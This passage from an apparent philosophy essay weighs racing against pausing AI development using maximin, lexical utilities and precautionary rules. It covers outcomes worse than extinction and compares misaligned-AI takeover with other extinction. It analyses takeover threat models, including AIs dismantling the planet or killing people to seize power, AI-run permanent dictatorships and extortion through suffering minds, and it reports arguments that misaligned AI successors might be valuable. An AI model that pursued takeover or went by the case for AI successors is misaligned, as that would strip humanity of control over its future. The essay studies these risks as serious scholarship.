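Stewart's second theorem uses a weaker form of precaution that has no clause about equal chances, so dropping that clause doesn't avoid the conflict. Suppose each option has one possible catastrophe, neither catastrophe is preferable to the other, and neither is negligibly unlikely. This form of precaution then makes an option unacceptable if it is sufficiently more likely to lead to its catastrophe. The theorem shows that this conflicts with the claim that at least one trade-off of the following kind is acceptable.

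| Plan | Score of 100 | Score of 70 | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 10% | 83% | 7% |
| Bold | 90% | 2% | 8% |

If a difference of one percentage point counts as "sufficiently more likely", the precautionary rule forbids the bold plan. Anyone who thinks that plan is permissible, or that the rule forbids a permissible plan in some other pair, must reject the rule.

Supporters of precaution therefore cannot answer the theorem by saying that the options are hard to compare. The proof is very short because the two conditions nearly contradict each other directly, as Boyer-Kassem had suspected of Peterson's conditions. A developer that gives strict priority to avoiding catastrophe already denies that such a trade-off is ever acceptable, but it cannot make occasional exceptions and keep the priority strict.

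Most defenders of precaution want exceptions to strict priority. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, finds a problem with each of two ways of making them. One is to overlook small differences in risk. Suppose a developer can speed up its work in 100 steps, each of which brings some benefit and adds a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of catastrophe. If the developer overlooks each increase, every plan is better than the slower one before it. But the fastest plan adds ten percentage points to the risk, which is too much to overlook, so the slowest plan is better than the fastest and the ranking is circular.

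The other way is to ignore catastrophic risks below some threshold. This keeps the ranking transitive but makes it impossible to judge policies separately. A government might find that each of 50 AI projects falls below the threshold while the 50 together exceed it. It would have to evaluate together all the projects it will ever consider, which Stefánsson points out is not feasible. Neither result applies to complete ignorance, where the chooser cannot say which outcomes are likelier, so they don't affect maximin in the cases its defenders intend it for.

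### Lexical utilities

In 2021 the philosophers Paul Bartha and C. Tyler DesRoches proposed a version of the precautionary principle meant to answer the charge of incoherence. Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, explains how it works. Every outcome has two utilities. The first, u1, is −1 for a catastrophe and 0 for anything else. The second, u2, measures ordinary costs and benefits. For an option a, the expected value of u1 is

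EU1(a) = −(probability that a leads to catastrophe).

The chooser picks the option with the higher EU1 and compares the expected values of u2 only to break a tie. With the probabilities used earlier for the four states (90%, 3%, 5% and 2%), the developer should therefore pause, as under Kavka's principle.

This model satisfies every standard axiom of expected utility theory except continuity, and it ranks all the options without cycles. It can also put worse catastrophes first by adding another level, with one utility for the worst catastrophe, another for lesser ones and a third for everything else. Strict priority is therefore coherent in the sense that it involves no contradiction. It is irrational only if rationality requires continuity, which is hard to show without simply assuming that some benefit could outweigh any given risk.

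However, the developer cannot always minimise the total chance of catastrophe while also giving priority to avoiding the worse one, even if both aims appeal to it. If one plan has a 1% chance of the worse catastrophe and another has a 20% chance of the lesser one, the first plan minimises the total chance, but only the second avoids the worse catastrophe.

Bartha and DesRoches defend their model mainly on practical grounds. Probabilities and values may be too vague for ordinary calculation, and within the range that matters in practice, people's preferences may look as if nothing could outweigh a catastrophe. *Trade‐offs and the precautionary principle* (Steel and Bartha, 2023) extends the model to several possible catastrophes. Under the extended model, the best choice minimises the expected number of catastrophes or, for a catastrophe after which nothing else matters, the probability that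 it happens.

The lexical model is a safe approximation to expected utility when the options' chances of catastrophe differ by enough. Suppose the gap between a catastrophe and the worst ordinary outcome is a million times the gap between the worst and best ordinary outcomes. The two models then agree whenever the chances of catastrophe differ by at least one in a million. Informed people disagree by whole percentage points about the risks of racing and pausing, so the approximation may be harmless there if catastrophe is that bad. It fails if the difference in risk is tiny, which is also when the lexical model is hardest to believe.

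### A tiny chance of something slightly worse

Suppose again that a takeover is slightly worse than extinction by pandemic, and that S3 is impossible. S2 has a probability of one in a billion, S4 has a probability of 99%, and S1 has nearly all the rest. Humanity almost certainly survives if the developer races and almost certainly dies out if it pauses. A developer that puts the worse catastrophe first must still pause, because racing has a one-in-a-billion chance of a takeover and pausing has none. Maximin also requires pausing. If the pandemic were slightly worse instead, the developer would have to race to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of S4, even if S2 had a probability of 99%.

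Minimising the total chance of catastrophe avoids this result, since extinction counts as a catastrophe too. But it has a similar problem, because it would favour a future of permanent misery just short of catastrophe over a flourishing one with a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe.

This preference is logically consistent, but it is far out of proportion to the difference between outcomes that are nearly equally bad. That is a powerful reason to reject strict priority between such outcomes. The objection is weaker if the worst outcome is in a different class from the others, as some people think certain futures worse than extinction are.

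### A series of milder catastrophes

One can also argue against strict priority without asking anyone to compare extremes. Imagine 20 catastrophes, each slightly milder than the one before. Making a disaster slightly milder doesn't seem worth doubling its chance. If so, a one-in-a-million chance of the worst catastrophe is better than a two-in-a-million chance of the second, which is better than a four-in-a-million chance of the third. After 19 doublings, the chance of the mildest is about 52%. By transitivity, a one-in-a-million chance of the worst catastrophe is better than a 52% chance of the mildest.

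If catastrophes are ranked from mildest to worst, with each only slightly worse than the one before, anyone who gives strict priority to avoiding the worst over avoiding the mildest must also give strict priority to avoiding some catastrophe over avoiding the one just below it. They would then have to accept any increase in the probability of the milder of these two to make the slightly worse one less likely.

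Stefánsson makes a similar objection to lexical utilities, using an example from the Covid-19 pandemic. A government's health advisers agree that avoiding a lockdown would send at most x − 1 extra patients to intensive care, and the government decides that the economic gain is worth it. Then the least trustworthy adviser arrives late and predicts x patients, which is only one more but is the number that counts as catastrophic. With lexical utilities, if there is any chance that he is right, no economic gain can justify avoiding the lockdown.

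The government could say that the line between an acceptable and a catastrophic number of patients is vague. But if one extra patient never moves the number across that line, the government should accept one more patient at every step in exchange for enough money, even though it still prefers the starting point to the end. Its preferences then form a cycle, and if it refuses to choose any option when it prefers another, it may have nothing left to choose. Stefánsson concludes that lexical utilities lead to choice cycles, paralysis, or enormous consequences from tiny differences. The first two are failures of the rule, whereas the third is only implausible, so a defender of the rule would do best to accept a sharp line.

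Human extinction may be the best place to draw a sharp boundary. Stefánsson grants that humanity dying out may differ in kind from humanity nearly dying out, although one could reply that extinction matters only because it limits how many people ever live. The wider category of existential catastrophe has no such natural boundary. It includes the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, and "most" begins just above half. A developer that gave the whole category strict priority would have to treat permanently losing 51% of that potential as infinitely more important to avoid than permanently losing 49%.

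### The cost of avoiding extreme conclusions

These results would count more heavily against strict priority if other theories avoided anything similar. *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2020) shows that avoiding them is difficult. In its example, someone on their deathbed has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that is good for ten years but has a 99.9% chance of working. Each later exchange multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every exchange looks worthwhile, but after 50,000 of them the ticket has less than one chance in 10^21 of working.

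According to Beckstead and Thomas, any theory applied to this series must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. A reckless theory implies that we should accept almost certain death for a minute chance of an immense reward. A timid theory implies that at some point we should reject a slightly riskier ticket, however large its reward. The same three options exist for bad outcomes, where a reckless theory ranks the certainty of a long period of misery above a minute chance of a sufficiently longer one.

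Ordinary expected value theory is also reckless about bad outcomes if there is no limit to how bad they can be, since it can require accepting near-certain extinction to avoid a tiny chance of something far worse. If that chance is one in a billion, the other outcome must be about a billion times as bad as extinction under expected value theory, but only slightly worse under strict priority. The small-probability argument therefore still counts against strict priority between similar catastrophes, but it cannot be a reason to prefer expected value theory in every case.

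Setting a limit on how bad an outcome can be avoids recklessness but creates other problems. Beckstead and Thomas describe a coin toss in which heads makes ten billion people suffer for a year and tails gives one person an enjoyable day. If that much suffering is already close to the limit, a theory with this limit implies that it would be better to raise the number who suffer to 10^80 if tails then brought a second enjoyable day. They consider timidity about bad outcomes, if anything, harder to accept than timidity about good ones. Ignoring extreme outcomes below some probability is no better, because near that threshold a tiny change in probability outweighs any difference in the stakes.

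### Caution without strict priority

In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), the philosopher Lara Buchak distinguishes two reasons for concentrating on worst cases. One is ambiguity-aversion, which means that when nobody can give precise probabilities, people should decide as if the true ones were unfavourable. The other is risk-avoidance, which means giving worse outcomes extra weight even when the probabilities are known. Either reason can support giving the worst case more weight without making it the only consideration.

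Stewart describes a rule that uses ambiguity aversion. The developer first keeps every option that is best on at least one reasonable set of probabilities. It then chooses the one whose lowest expected utility across those sets is highest. Suppose the developer thinks S3 and S4 have a 10% chance each but cannot say whether S1 and S2 have 60% and 20% or the reverse. Race has an expected utility of 69 on the first set of probabilities and 29 on the second, while Pause has 58 and 62. Each is best on one set, so the developer keeps both in the first step. It then pauses because Pause's lowest value, 58, is higher than Race's, 29. If it could not rule out any probabilities, the second step would be the same as maximin, and S3 would bring back the tie.

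Buchak prefers risk-avoidance because she thinks it identifies the ethical facts that matter to people who defend precaution. This seems right for existential catastrophe. If caution depended only on ambiguity, the case for it would disappear once we knew that the chance of extinction was exactly 10%.

Her own theory of risk, which Beckstead and Thomas summarise, applies a function to the probability of getting an outcome at least as good as a given one. If the function squares that probability, a 92% chance of avoiding catastrophe counts as about 85%, so the 8% risk counts as about 15%. With the four probabilities used above, expected utility favoured pausing only if every catastrophe scored below −2,640, whereas this risk-averse version favours it below about −1,280. The developer would therefore pause even if it thought catastrophe only about half as bad, but it still has to say how bad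 catastrophe is. This kind of risk aversion doesn't solve the deathbed problem either, since Beckstead and Thomas show that it remains reckless unless utility has a limit.

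## Outcomes worse than extinction

The lowest score in the example table is 0, given to both human extinction and takeover. Extinction leaves nobody to suffer, but a future could consist mostly of lives that many people would consider worse than no life. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) cites a study in which most of the severely ill hospital patients rated incontinence, dependence on a feeding tube and being unable to leave bed as worse than death. These ratings were largely predictions about conditions the patients had not experienced. Stronger evidence comes from people in very bad health who choose to die where the law allows it.

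### What could lie below

One possibility is astronomical suffering, meaning severe suffering that vastly exceeds all the suffering on Earth so far. The number of victims could be very large if civilisation spreads into space. Sotala and Gloor mention an estimate that a single star could support 10^25 minds. If one in a trillion of these lived in hellish conditions, that would be ten trillion minds, more than a thousand times the number of people alive today.

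Another possibility is permanent oppression of the survivors. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of Cambodia's population in four years. *Stable totalitarianism*, an article from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, considers such a regime lasting for millennia and calls it "as bad (or even worse) than extinction".

Some bleak futures belong in neither group. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Facing Up to the Worst* points out that a dystopia involves astronomical suffering only if its scale is also astronomical, for example because it spreads to other planets. *Risks of astronomical suffering (s-risks)* gives the example of a misaligned AI that keeps humans as pets. This would be an existential catastrophe, but those humans might well prefer it to death.

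### Worse for whom

On a total view, which adds up the happiness and suffering in all lives, a future is worse than extinction if the lives still to come contain more suffering than happiness. A large amount of suffering does not by itself make a future worse than extinction. Classical utilitarians think happiness can offset suffering, so Sotala and Gloor expect them to accept a period in which most lives are miserable, or a permanently miserable minority, if enough happiness comes with it.

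Other views give suffering priority. Some people believe no amount of happiness can make up for torture. If they are right, a future with ten trillion happy lives and one tortured life is worse than a painless extinction, and the same may be true of any future we could realistically hope for. The good outcome that scores 100 in S1 might then belong below 0. Milder versions give suffering extra weight but allow happiness to outweigh it, so it takes less suffering to make a future worse than extinction than it would on the total view.

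On other views, only harms to existing people count. If this means people alive now, extinction is bad because it kills about eight billion people, and oppression is worse only if they would be better off dead. It would hardly matter whether an oppressive regime lasted a century or a million years, unless it kept them alive that long. A common variant is that it isn't bad if happy people never come into existence, but the misery of anyone who does come to exist counts. On this variant, extinction is much less bad than it would be if those missing happy lives counted, but astronomical suffering is just as bad.

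### How racing could lead there

Sotala and Gloor argue that superintelligence could either cause astronomical suffering or cure it. A superintelligence might become what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-maker with no superior or rival. It could then prevent almost any outcome it wanted to, so much would depend on its values.

A hurried developer might get those values nearly, but not quite, right. An AI that shares most human values will probably want to fill the universe with new lives, so a single mistake about how they should go could affect an enormous number of them. Sotala and Gloor recall that some people in Victorian London opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because they feared it would cause improper dreams, which they considered worse than the pain. An AI that learned its values from people could give far too much weight to a conviction like that. The resulting future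 might contain much more suffering than one run by an AI with completely alien goals.

The risk of an outcome worse than extinction doesn't necessarily shrink as safety work proceeds. If racing would lead to extinction by an AI with alien goals, a pause that only partly solved alignment might instead lead to an AI with goals close to ours but wrong in a way that causes great suffering. An AI with alien goals might also cause suffering, since it could build workers that feel pain if pain were an efficient way to steer them, though whether its civilisation would be good or bad overall is a separate question.

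A race could also produce several powerful AIs in conflict with one another. One of them could extort concessions by creating suffering minds or threatening to. This would work only against an opponent that cares about suffering, so an AI with good values would be a better target than an indifferent one.

Even if the developer's AI does exactly what it is told, someone might use it to rule forever. Past totalitarian regimes were short-lived. The economist Bryan Caplan asked on Econlib (2005) whether that was inherent or luck, and identified succession as their weak point. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and life in China became more normal after Mao. A regime might try to raise loyal successors in isolation, but as long as freer countries exist, it has to expose them to outside influences or fall behind.

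AI could remove this weakness. 80,000 Hours describes a dictator who leaves an AI in charge of the army and the surveillance system, with digital error correction to keep the AI's goals from changing after the dictator dies. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that a regime could secure permanent loyalty from AI supporters much more easily than from human ones.

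People who want their own country to win the race usually fear that a foreign dictator will win it instead. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that an American monopoly on superintelligence could also empower dictators at home. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) found that the features of AI systems that support authoritarianism, such as centralised data and weak oversight, do not correspond neatly to types of regime. Those systems are far from making permanent authoritarian rule possible, but the finding is a reason not to treat a democratic developer as a guarantee against it.

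### How pausing could lead there

If a rival keeps building AI during a unilateral pause and gets AI that obeys it, the rival can make its own rule permanent by the same means.

A system for enforcing a stop could also become oppressive, which is mainly a worry about a worldwide halt. Caplan warned on Econlib (2008) that exaggerated fears of doomsday could become the rationale for a world government, which might then turn totalitarian. He gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* describes a less dramatic path, in which surveillance that is necessary to stop people from using dangerous AI undergoes "mission creep".

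These warnings apply less to a halt that works. 80,000 Hours notes that most, and possibly all, of the plausible routes to lasting totalitarianism rely on advanced AI. A successful halt would keep advanced AI from its enforcers too, unless they exempted themselves, so the worst case is a halt with that exemption.

Finally, a pause could prolong suffering that a superintelligence would have ended. Humans slaughtered an estimated 68 billion animals for food in 2012, many of them after lives in factory farms, and wild animals suffer in far greater numbers. A pause of a few years would add a few years of this suffering, which is terrible but not astronomical by the definition above. It would become astronomical if the world never found a way to end it and carried the same practices into space. A superintelligence might not end it either. Leighton and Veldran (2026) argue in *The Moral Blind Spot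 in AI Governance* that AI aligned with society's present values could lock in and expand practices such as factory farming, so finishing the AI sooner might increase the suffering.

### Maximin with a lower floor

Two more states show how maximin ranks racing and pausing when some outcomes are worse than extinction. In S6, racing produces AI that nearly shares human values and fills the future with suffering, while pausing gives the developer time to correct the mistake. In S7, racing goes well, but if the developer pauses, a rival uses obedient AI to make an oppressive regime permanent. We can leave out S5, the state with the careless rival, because its lowest score is only 0.

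| Option | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 | S6 | S7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 100 | 0 | 0 | 90 | −1,000 | 100 |
| Pause | 70 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 80 | −100 |

Maximin now favours Pause, whose worst score is −100 against −1,000 for Race. Extinction no longer affects the ranking, which depends only on each option's lowest score. Even if the developer learned that the pandemic in S4 was almost certain, or decided that a takeover was somewhat worse than a pandemic, maximin would still require it to pause. Without S6, Race's worst score would be 0 and maximin would favour Race.

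Someone who thinks a rival's permanent rule would be worse than extinction, and sees no comparable danger in racing, has a maximin argument for racing. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning that officials could come to reason this way, as in the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", and accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind.

The argument fails if racing can lead to something equally bad. The argument for pausing has the same weakness, because a rival that carries on during the pause may make the near miss that the developer would have made. If we add a state in which that happens, both options score −1,000 there and maximin ties again, as it did at 0 with S3. A tyrant's regime could also be as bad as a near miss. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* suggests that the worst futures may come from AI that faithfully serves fanatics, who could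 spread their rule through space and punish their enemies forever.

Bostrom rejected maximin because extinction is always possible, so following the rule would mean doing whatever is best on the assumption that extinction is coming, and therefore partying as if there were no tomorrow. Sotala and Gloor reply that extinction isn't the worst case, and that maximin correctly implies we should avoid the worst suffering. Their reply works if some available action rules that suffering out. Otherwise, Bostrom's objection still applies, because maximin gives no reason to take any precaution.

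### If there is no floor

Maximin assumes that each option has a worst outcome, but if suffering has no limit, an option may not have one. Suppose racing could lead to scores of −1, −2, −3 and so on without end, while pausing could never score below −100. A natural extension of maximin favours pausing, since racing has outcomes worse than anything pausing could lead to. But if pausing could also lead to endlessly lower scores, then for every outcome of one option the other has a worse one, and the extended rule favours neither, even if racing's scores fall a thousand times faster.

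Physics probably limits the number of victims, because the matter and energy within reach can support only so many minds. It is harder to say how intensely each could suffer. Sotala and Gloor suggest that future technology may create states of mind worse than any possible with present biology, and *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) describes the potential for AI suffering as "limited only by our imagination". That description is better evidence that the limit is unknown than that no limit exists.

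A limit on how bad outcomes can get wouldn't help maximin much. Building and pausing are subject to the same physics, so if both can reach the limit, their worst cases tie. A small difference could still break the tie, as in S3. Bostrom estimated that every second of delay in colonising space loses 10^14 potential lives. If all those lives would have been hellish, a pause prevents them, so its worst case is slightly less bad. Maximin would then require the developer to pause for that reason alone.

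### Whether such outcomes are too improbable to matter

80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century below 1%, and stresses that the calculation is rough. Sotala and Gloor consider astronomical suffering about as probable as extinction, but they support this by describing ways it could happen, without giving an estimate. The Center for Reducing Suffering itself asks whether the more speculative scenarios resemble Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands money by threatening a harm so vast that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify paying.

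One reason for optimism is that hardly anyone wants a terrible future. Sotala and Gloor discuss an argument that people are "not evil, just lazy" and that factory farming will end once growing meat from cells is cheaper. But *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey that asked 1,084 people whether we should create hell, if it didn't exist, to punish evil people forever. Between 11% and 14% of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan agreed, and confirmed in other answers that the punishment should be eternal and that at least 1% of humanity deserves it. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey the figure was 19% to 25%. People who agree with this in a survey may never act on it, but their answers make it harder to assume that nobody would try to create a hell.

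The complaint that such outcomes are too improbable is part of the small-probability argument against strict priority and maximin, but a developer that weighs probabilities can take it into account. Suppose racing lowers the chance of extinction by one percentage point but raises the chance of a hellish future by 0.1 percentage points. If a good future scores 100 and extinction 0, racing has the higher expected score unless the hellish future scores below −900. A classical utilitarian who considers the hellish future as bad as the good one is good would score it at −100 and race. Someone who gives suffering ten times the weight of happiness would score it at −1,000 and pause.

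The harder problem is that the tenth of a point could have the opposite sign. Near misses, extortion and permanent regimes can follow from racing or from a rival's work during a pause, and nobody has good evidence about which is more likely. Sotala and Gloor recommend precautions that apply either way. Developers could give an AI a simple fallback goal in case its main one fails a safety check, or avoid building a complete description of human values into it, so that a small error could not make it pursue the opposite of those values. A developer that paused could publish this research but would have no way to make its rivals use it.

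## Whether takeover by misaligned AI is worse than other extinction

The example table scores both a takeover and a fatal pandemic at 0, but several rules gave different advice when one was even slightly worse than the other. Leaving aside the hellish futures just described, the two outcomes differ in how many people die and in who, if anyone, inherits the universe afterwards.

In Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), a written online discussion, the philosopher William MacAskill distinguishes human extinction, in which humans and their descendants die out, from total extinction, in which no intelligent life from Earth is left. A pandemic that kills everyone could lead to total extinction, but an AI takeover that kills everyone would leave the AI. Toby Tremlett, who hosted the discussion, thinks a world containing only unconscious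 AI should count as extinct too.

### How many people a takeover would kill

In S4 the pandemic kills everyone, whereas a takeover might not. Nate Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI would find it easier to take people apart for materials than to watch them closely enough to stop them building a rival superintelligence. A reply to it puts the chance of billions of deaths closer to 50% than 99%.

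Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* offers a more detailed guess, in which a takeover kills about half of the people then alive on average and has a 25% chance of killing everyone. The largest danger is industrial growth, since an AI might boil the oceans or dismantle the planet for energy and materials. But sparing people would probably delay its expansion by less than a month, and would take up well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach, so even a faint wish to keep people alive could be enough to save them. The notes give an 85% chance that the AI has such a wish, because of its training or because some other civilisation would reward it for sparing us. They also give about a 20% chance that a faint wish would not be enough, for example because several AIs are racing to expand. Together, these estimates imply about a 70% chance that a faint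 wish exists and saves people from the expansion. The AI might still kill many people to seize power.

One reader of the notes puts the chance that the AI would care about people even a little at 10–15% at most. He argues that if training had produced a concern for people that survived the AI's growth into a superintelligence, alignment would have worked well enough to prevent the takeover. This is a good objection to relying on training, but it doesn't address the possibility of rewards from elsewhere, which he thinks is unlikely for other reasons.

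For people alive today, a takeover looks somewhat less bad than certain death, unless the survivors' lives would be worse than death. But Redwood Research expects the survivors to have no power, and perhaps to live in shelters on a ruined planet or as digital copies.

### Whether intelligence would evolve again

An engineered pandemic would probably spare most other species, and one of them might eventually build a civilisation. MacAskill imagines a *Gorilla sapiens*, and he expects life on Earth to last up to about a billion more years, which would leave plenty of time for such a species to evolve. An AI that destroyed the biosphere would end that possibility. Even an AI that spared other species would have little reason to let their descendants become a rival.

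The philosopher Andreas Mogensen doubts that the gorillas would get that far. In Tremlett's symposium he suggests that technology that accumulates across generations may be an evolutionary accident. Eyes and flight evolved several times, but this kind of culture has appeared only once on Earth. If he is right, an engineered pandemic may be the most likely route to total extinction. MacAskill estimates a 1–5% chance of passing a point this century after which intelligence never reappears.

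So re-evolution makes S4 a little less final than it looks, but it seems too doubtful to carry much of the comparison.

### Who would settle the stars instead

If humanity dies of a pandemic, the galaxies it might have settled remain open to any aliens who can reach them. An AI that took over Earth would probably try to claim them for itself. *Alien colonization of Earth's impact* argues that this makes a takeover worse than a biotechnology disaster, provided that aliens would do something worthwhile with the space. The post tentatively suggests that they would, because fun and learning helped humans survive, so evolution may have produced a taste for them elsewhere.

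A comment under the post estimates that preventing a takeover by misaligned AI is about three times as important as preventing extinction from other causes. It assumes that other civilisations would eventually reach 70% of the space humanity would otherwise have settled, that they would use it as well as humans, and that a misaligned AI would make nothing of value. Extinction would then lose 30% of the value of a human future, while takeover would lose all of it.

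To see what happens under other assumptions, let a human future be worth 1 and an empty universe 0. Let q be the share of the space that others would settle in our absence, a the value of what they would do with it compared with what humans would do, and m the value of the AI's future. Ignoring re-evolution, extinction leaves a future worth q × a, and takeover leaves one worth m. Takeover is the worse catastrophe if

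m < q × a.

If we are alone, q is 0, and a takeover is worse only if the AI's future has negative value.

Maxime Riché's *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* examines two hypotheses that would make q × a large: that other civilisations will claim most resources whether or not humanity reaches space, and that they would do about as much good with them as humanity would. In the symposium he cites his own estimate that others would recover at least 84% of what humanity would have used. With that figure and the same assumptions about value, preventing a takeover would be about six times as important as preventing extinction. The estimate relies on a disputed decision theory in which our choices are evidence about what similar beings choose elsewhere.

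MacAskill is sympathetic to treating humanity as a typical civilisation, but if people can make their own future much better or much worse, he finds it unclear which of those futures should represent the average alien one. Another participant, the grantmaker Tyler John, asked whether releasing a misaligned AI would be much like letting aliens take over. Riché thinks not, because an alien civilisation has some chance of aligning its own AI with good values, whereas we already know that a misaligned AI has gone wrong.

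The displacement argument also requires the AI to expand into space and keep the territory it takes. A comment under *Alien colonization of Earth's impact* points out that many AI catastrophes could leave room for aliens, and warns against being more than 90% confident about any feature of the world after such a catastrophe. This weakens the argument but doesn't reverse it, because an AI that never expanded into space would leave distant galaxies as open to others as a pandemic that caused human extinction would.

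### What the AI's own future would be worth

People disagree most about m. Greg Colbourn, a campaigner for a moratorium on AI development, thinks it is 0. He expects a single AI to take over that is not conscious and shares no human values, and he doubts that a mind with no biology or evolutionary history in common with ours would be conscious. Fin Moorhouse, who works with MacAskill, replies that the last common ancestor of octopuses and vertebrates was a simple worm, so consciousness either evolved separately in octopuses or was already present in a creature with about a thousand nerves. Either possibility suggests that consciousness is easy to produce. MacAskill puts the chance that a takeover would lead to many conscious AIs at 80% or more. Another participant, David Manheim, finds this surprising because unconscious systems might be simpler and more useful. All of this comes from Tremlett's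 symposium, and none of it is strong evidence either way.

Knowing that an AI was conscious would not settle whether its takeover would be worse than another form of extinction. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano points out that an AI might be conscious and deserve kind treatment, yet still want things that would make the universe worthless. What it does with the universe matters more for the long run than how its own life goes. Christiano finds it just as reasonable to compare AI to a company such as PepsiCo, expanding through space in pursuit of something like profit, as to make the more common comparison to a child who will grow up with strange tastes.

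Christiano does not conclude that every misaligned AI would be worthless. He calls an AI a "good successor" if handing it the world would be better than a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of aligned AI. This standard is demanding, because if extinction is worth 0 and aligned AI is worth 1, a good successor must be worth more than 0.9. If aliens would make good use of 70% of the space after our extinction, the threshold rises to 0.97.

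Christiano's best candidate is a civilisation that evolved inside a computer simulation of Earth. Such beings would have a history like ours, and we might owe them what we would want from them if our positions were reversed. Developers don't make AI this way. When pressed for a number, he guessed that the value of what misaligned AIs would do makes up for about 25% of what we lose by failing to align them, and said that further thought could move this to 0% or above 90%. He still much prefers aligned AI, because it lets people keep thinking before they do anything irreversible.

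Matthew Barnett, who is not the Barnett of Barnett and Scher, takes the most favourable view of AI successors. In *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, he considers misaligned AIs comparable to humans in moral value. He argues that AIs will probably be conscious if consciousness is a physical process, and that they will probably share many of our moral concepts because they learn from human writing. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he suspects that people who expect a worthless future are picturing a "paperclip maximiser", an AI that turns everything into paperclips. He compares takeover to one generation replacing another. An asteroid that destroyed all complex life would end civilisation, but AIs could carry it on. He thinks anyone who calls the two outcomes equally bad is probably favouring the human species for its own sake.

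Barnett is right to ask for an argument for Colbourn's m of 0, but his own figure of roughly 1 needs one too. An AI can learn human moral concepts without caring about them, as a fraudster does. Its developers presumably also tried to teach it not to seize power, and an AI that takes over has failed to absorb at least that lesson. We should therefore expect its values to be further from ours than those of a typical AI trained on the same data.

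In a different objection, a commenter replying to *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* expects most valuable lives to come from people deliberately using resources to create good lives, not as a by-product of economic activity. If they were mostly a by-product, it might not matter much who was in charge, since any economy would need workers. A human civilisation would include some people who want to create good lives, but nobody knows whether an AI civilisation would want to. The commenter concedes that this is not a clear and strong case against AI successors.

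MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, treats extinction and misaligned takeover alike, as futures worth roughly nothing. He does this to simplify a different comparison, between avoiding catastrophe and improving the futures in which humanity avoids it. He thinks humanity has a better than 80% chance of avoiding both catastrophes this century, but expects the resulting future to be less than 10% as good as the best feasible one. On those figures, removing all risk of catastrophe would gain 0.2 × 10% = 2% of the best future's value, while making every future without catastrophe as good as possible would gain 0.8 × 90% = 72%, or 36 times as much. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better, Not Just Prevent Extinction*, defends this view and credits MacAskill's series with dramatically changing his priorities.

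If MacAskill is right about how far human futures will fall short, an AI successor would need to achieve less to match them. If the human future is worth 10% of the best feasible one, an AI civilisation worth 5% would have an m of 0.5. MacAskill allows that AIs could even reach a near-best future if they arrived at the right moral view and acted on it. In *Discussion Thread* (2025), the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt goes further in separating AI risk from extinction. He thinks reducing AI risk is almost entirely about improving the futures in which intelligence from Earth survives, including those in which all humans die.

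### Rankings under different views of population ethics

On the total view, takeover is worse than extinction if m is less than q × a. With Christiano's m of 25%, takeover is worse if aliens would settle 70% of the space and use it as well as we would. If they would use it only 30% as well, q × a falls to 0.21, just below the 0.25 for takeover, and extinction is slightly worse. With Barnett's m of about 1, extinction is worse even if the universe is full of aliens who would use the space well.

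If only people alive now count, the comparison depends on how many of today's eight billion people would die and how any survivors would live. Redwood Research guesses that takeover would kill about half of those people, which would make it the lesser catastrophe, since extinction would kill them all.

Michael St Jules, an independent researcher who took part in the symposium, holds the asymmetric view from the previous section, which counts the misery of new people as bad but not the absence of happy ones. On his view, a flourishing AI civilisation would not compensate for anyone's death. A takeover that killed fewer people than another catastrophe could also be worse than it if the AI civilisation contained enough suffering minds.

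If a misaligned AI later took resources that a distant alien civilisation would have used, that could matter even to people who don't care whether new lives begin. Our choices today change which humans are born later, as Parfit argued, but MacAskill notes that they don't change who lives in that civilisation. The AI would therefore harm particular individuals who would have existed anyway.

Value may also stop growing in proportion to resources. MacAskill imagines a happy, peaceful society that never leaves the solar system and lasts five billion years. About 10^22 stars are within reach, but he finds it hard to believe that such a society would achieve less than one part in 10^22 of all possible value. If he is right, an AI that took the stars and left people a healthy Earth could preserve a large part of what matters. But people would keep Earth only on the AI's terms, which is a serious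 loss for anyone who values self-government. If every star counts equally, the same outcome would be nearly as bad as losing everything, unless the AI did something worthwhile with the other stars.

### How the ranking affects three options

Suppose the developer's government could also bring about a verified halt. Because this halt is long, it is worse than a pause if alignment would have worked anyway. But it allows more time for research, and it stops the rival in S3. We assume that alignment then succeeds in both S2 and S3. The halt does not protect against the pandemic.

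| Option | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 | Worst score | Worst score if extinction scores 10 | Worst score if takeover scores 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 100 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Pause | 70 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Verified halt | 40 | 95 | 95 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

With both catastrophes at 0, all three options tie under maximin. If takeover is worse and extinction scores 10, the halt has the best worst case, while Race and Pause still tie because of S3. Under maximin, the view that takeover is the worst outcome therefore supports halting together but gives no reason to stop alone. If extinction is worse, Race does best, as it did when Pause was the only alternative.

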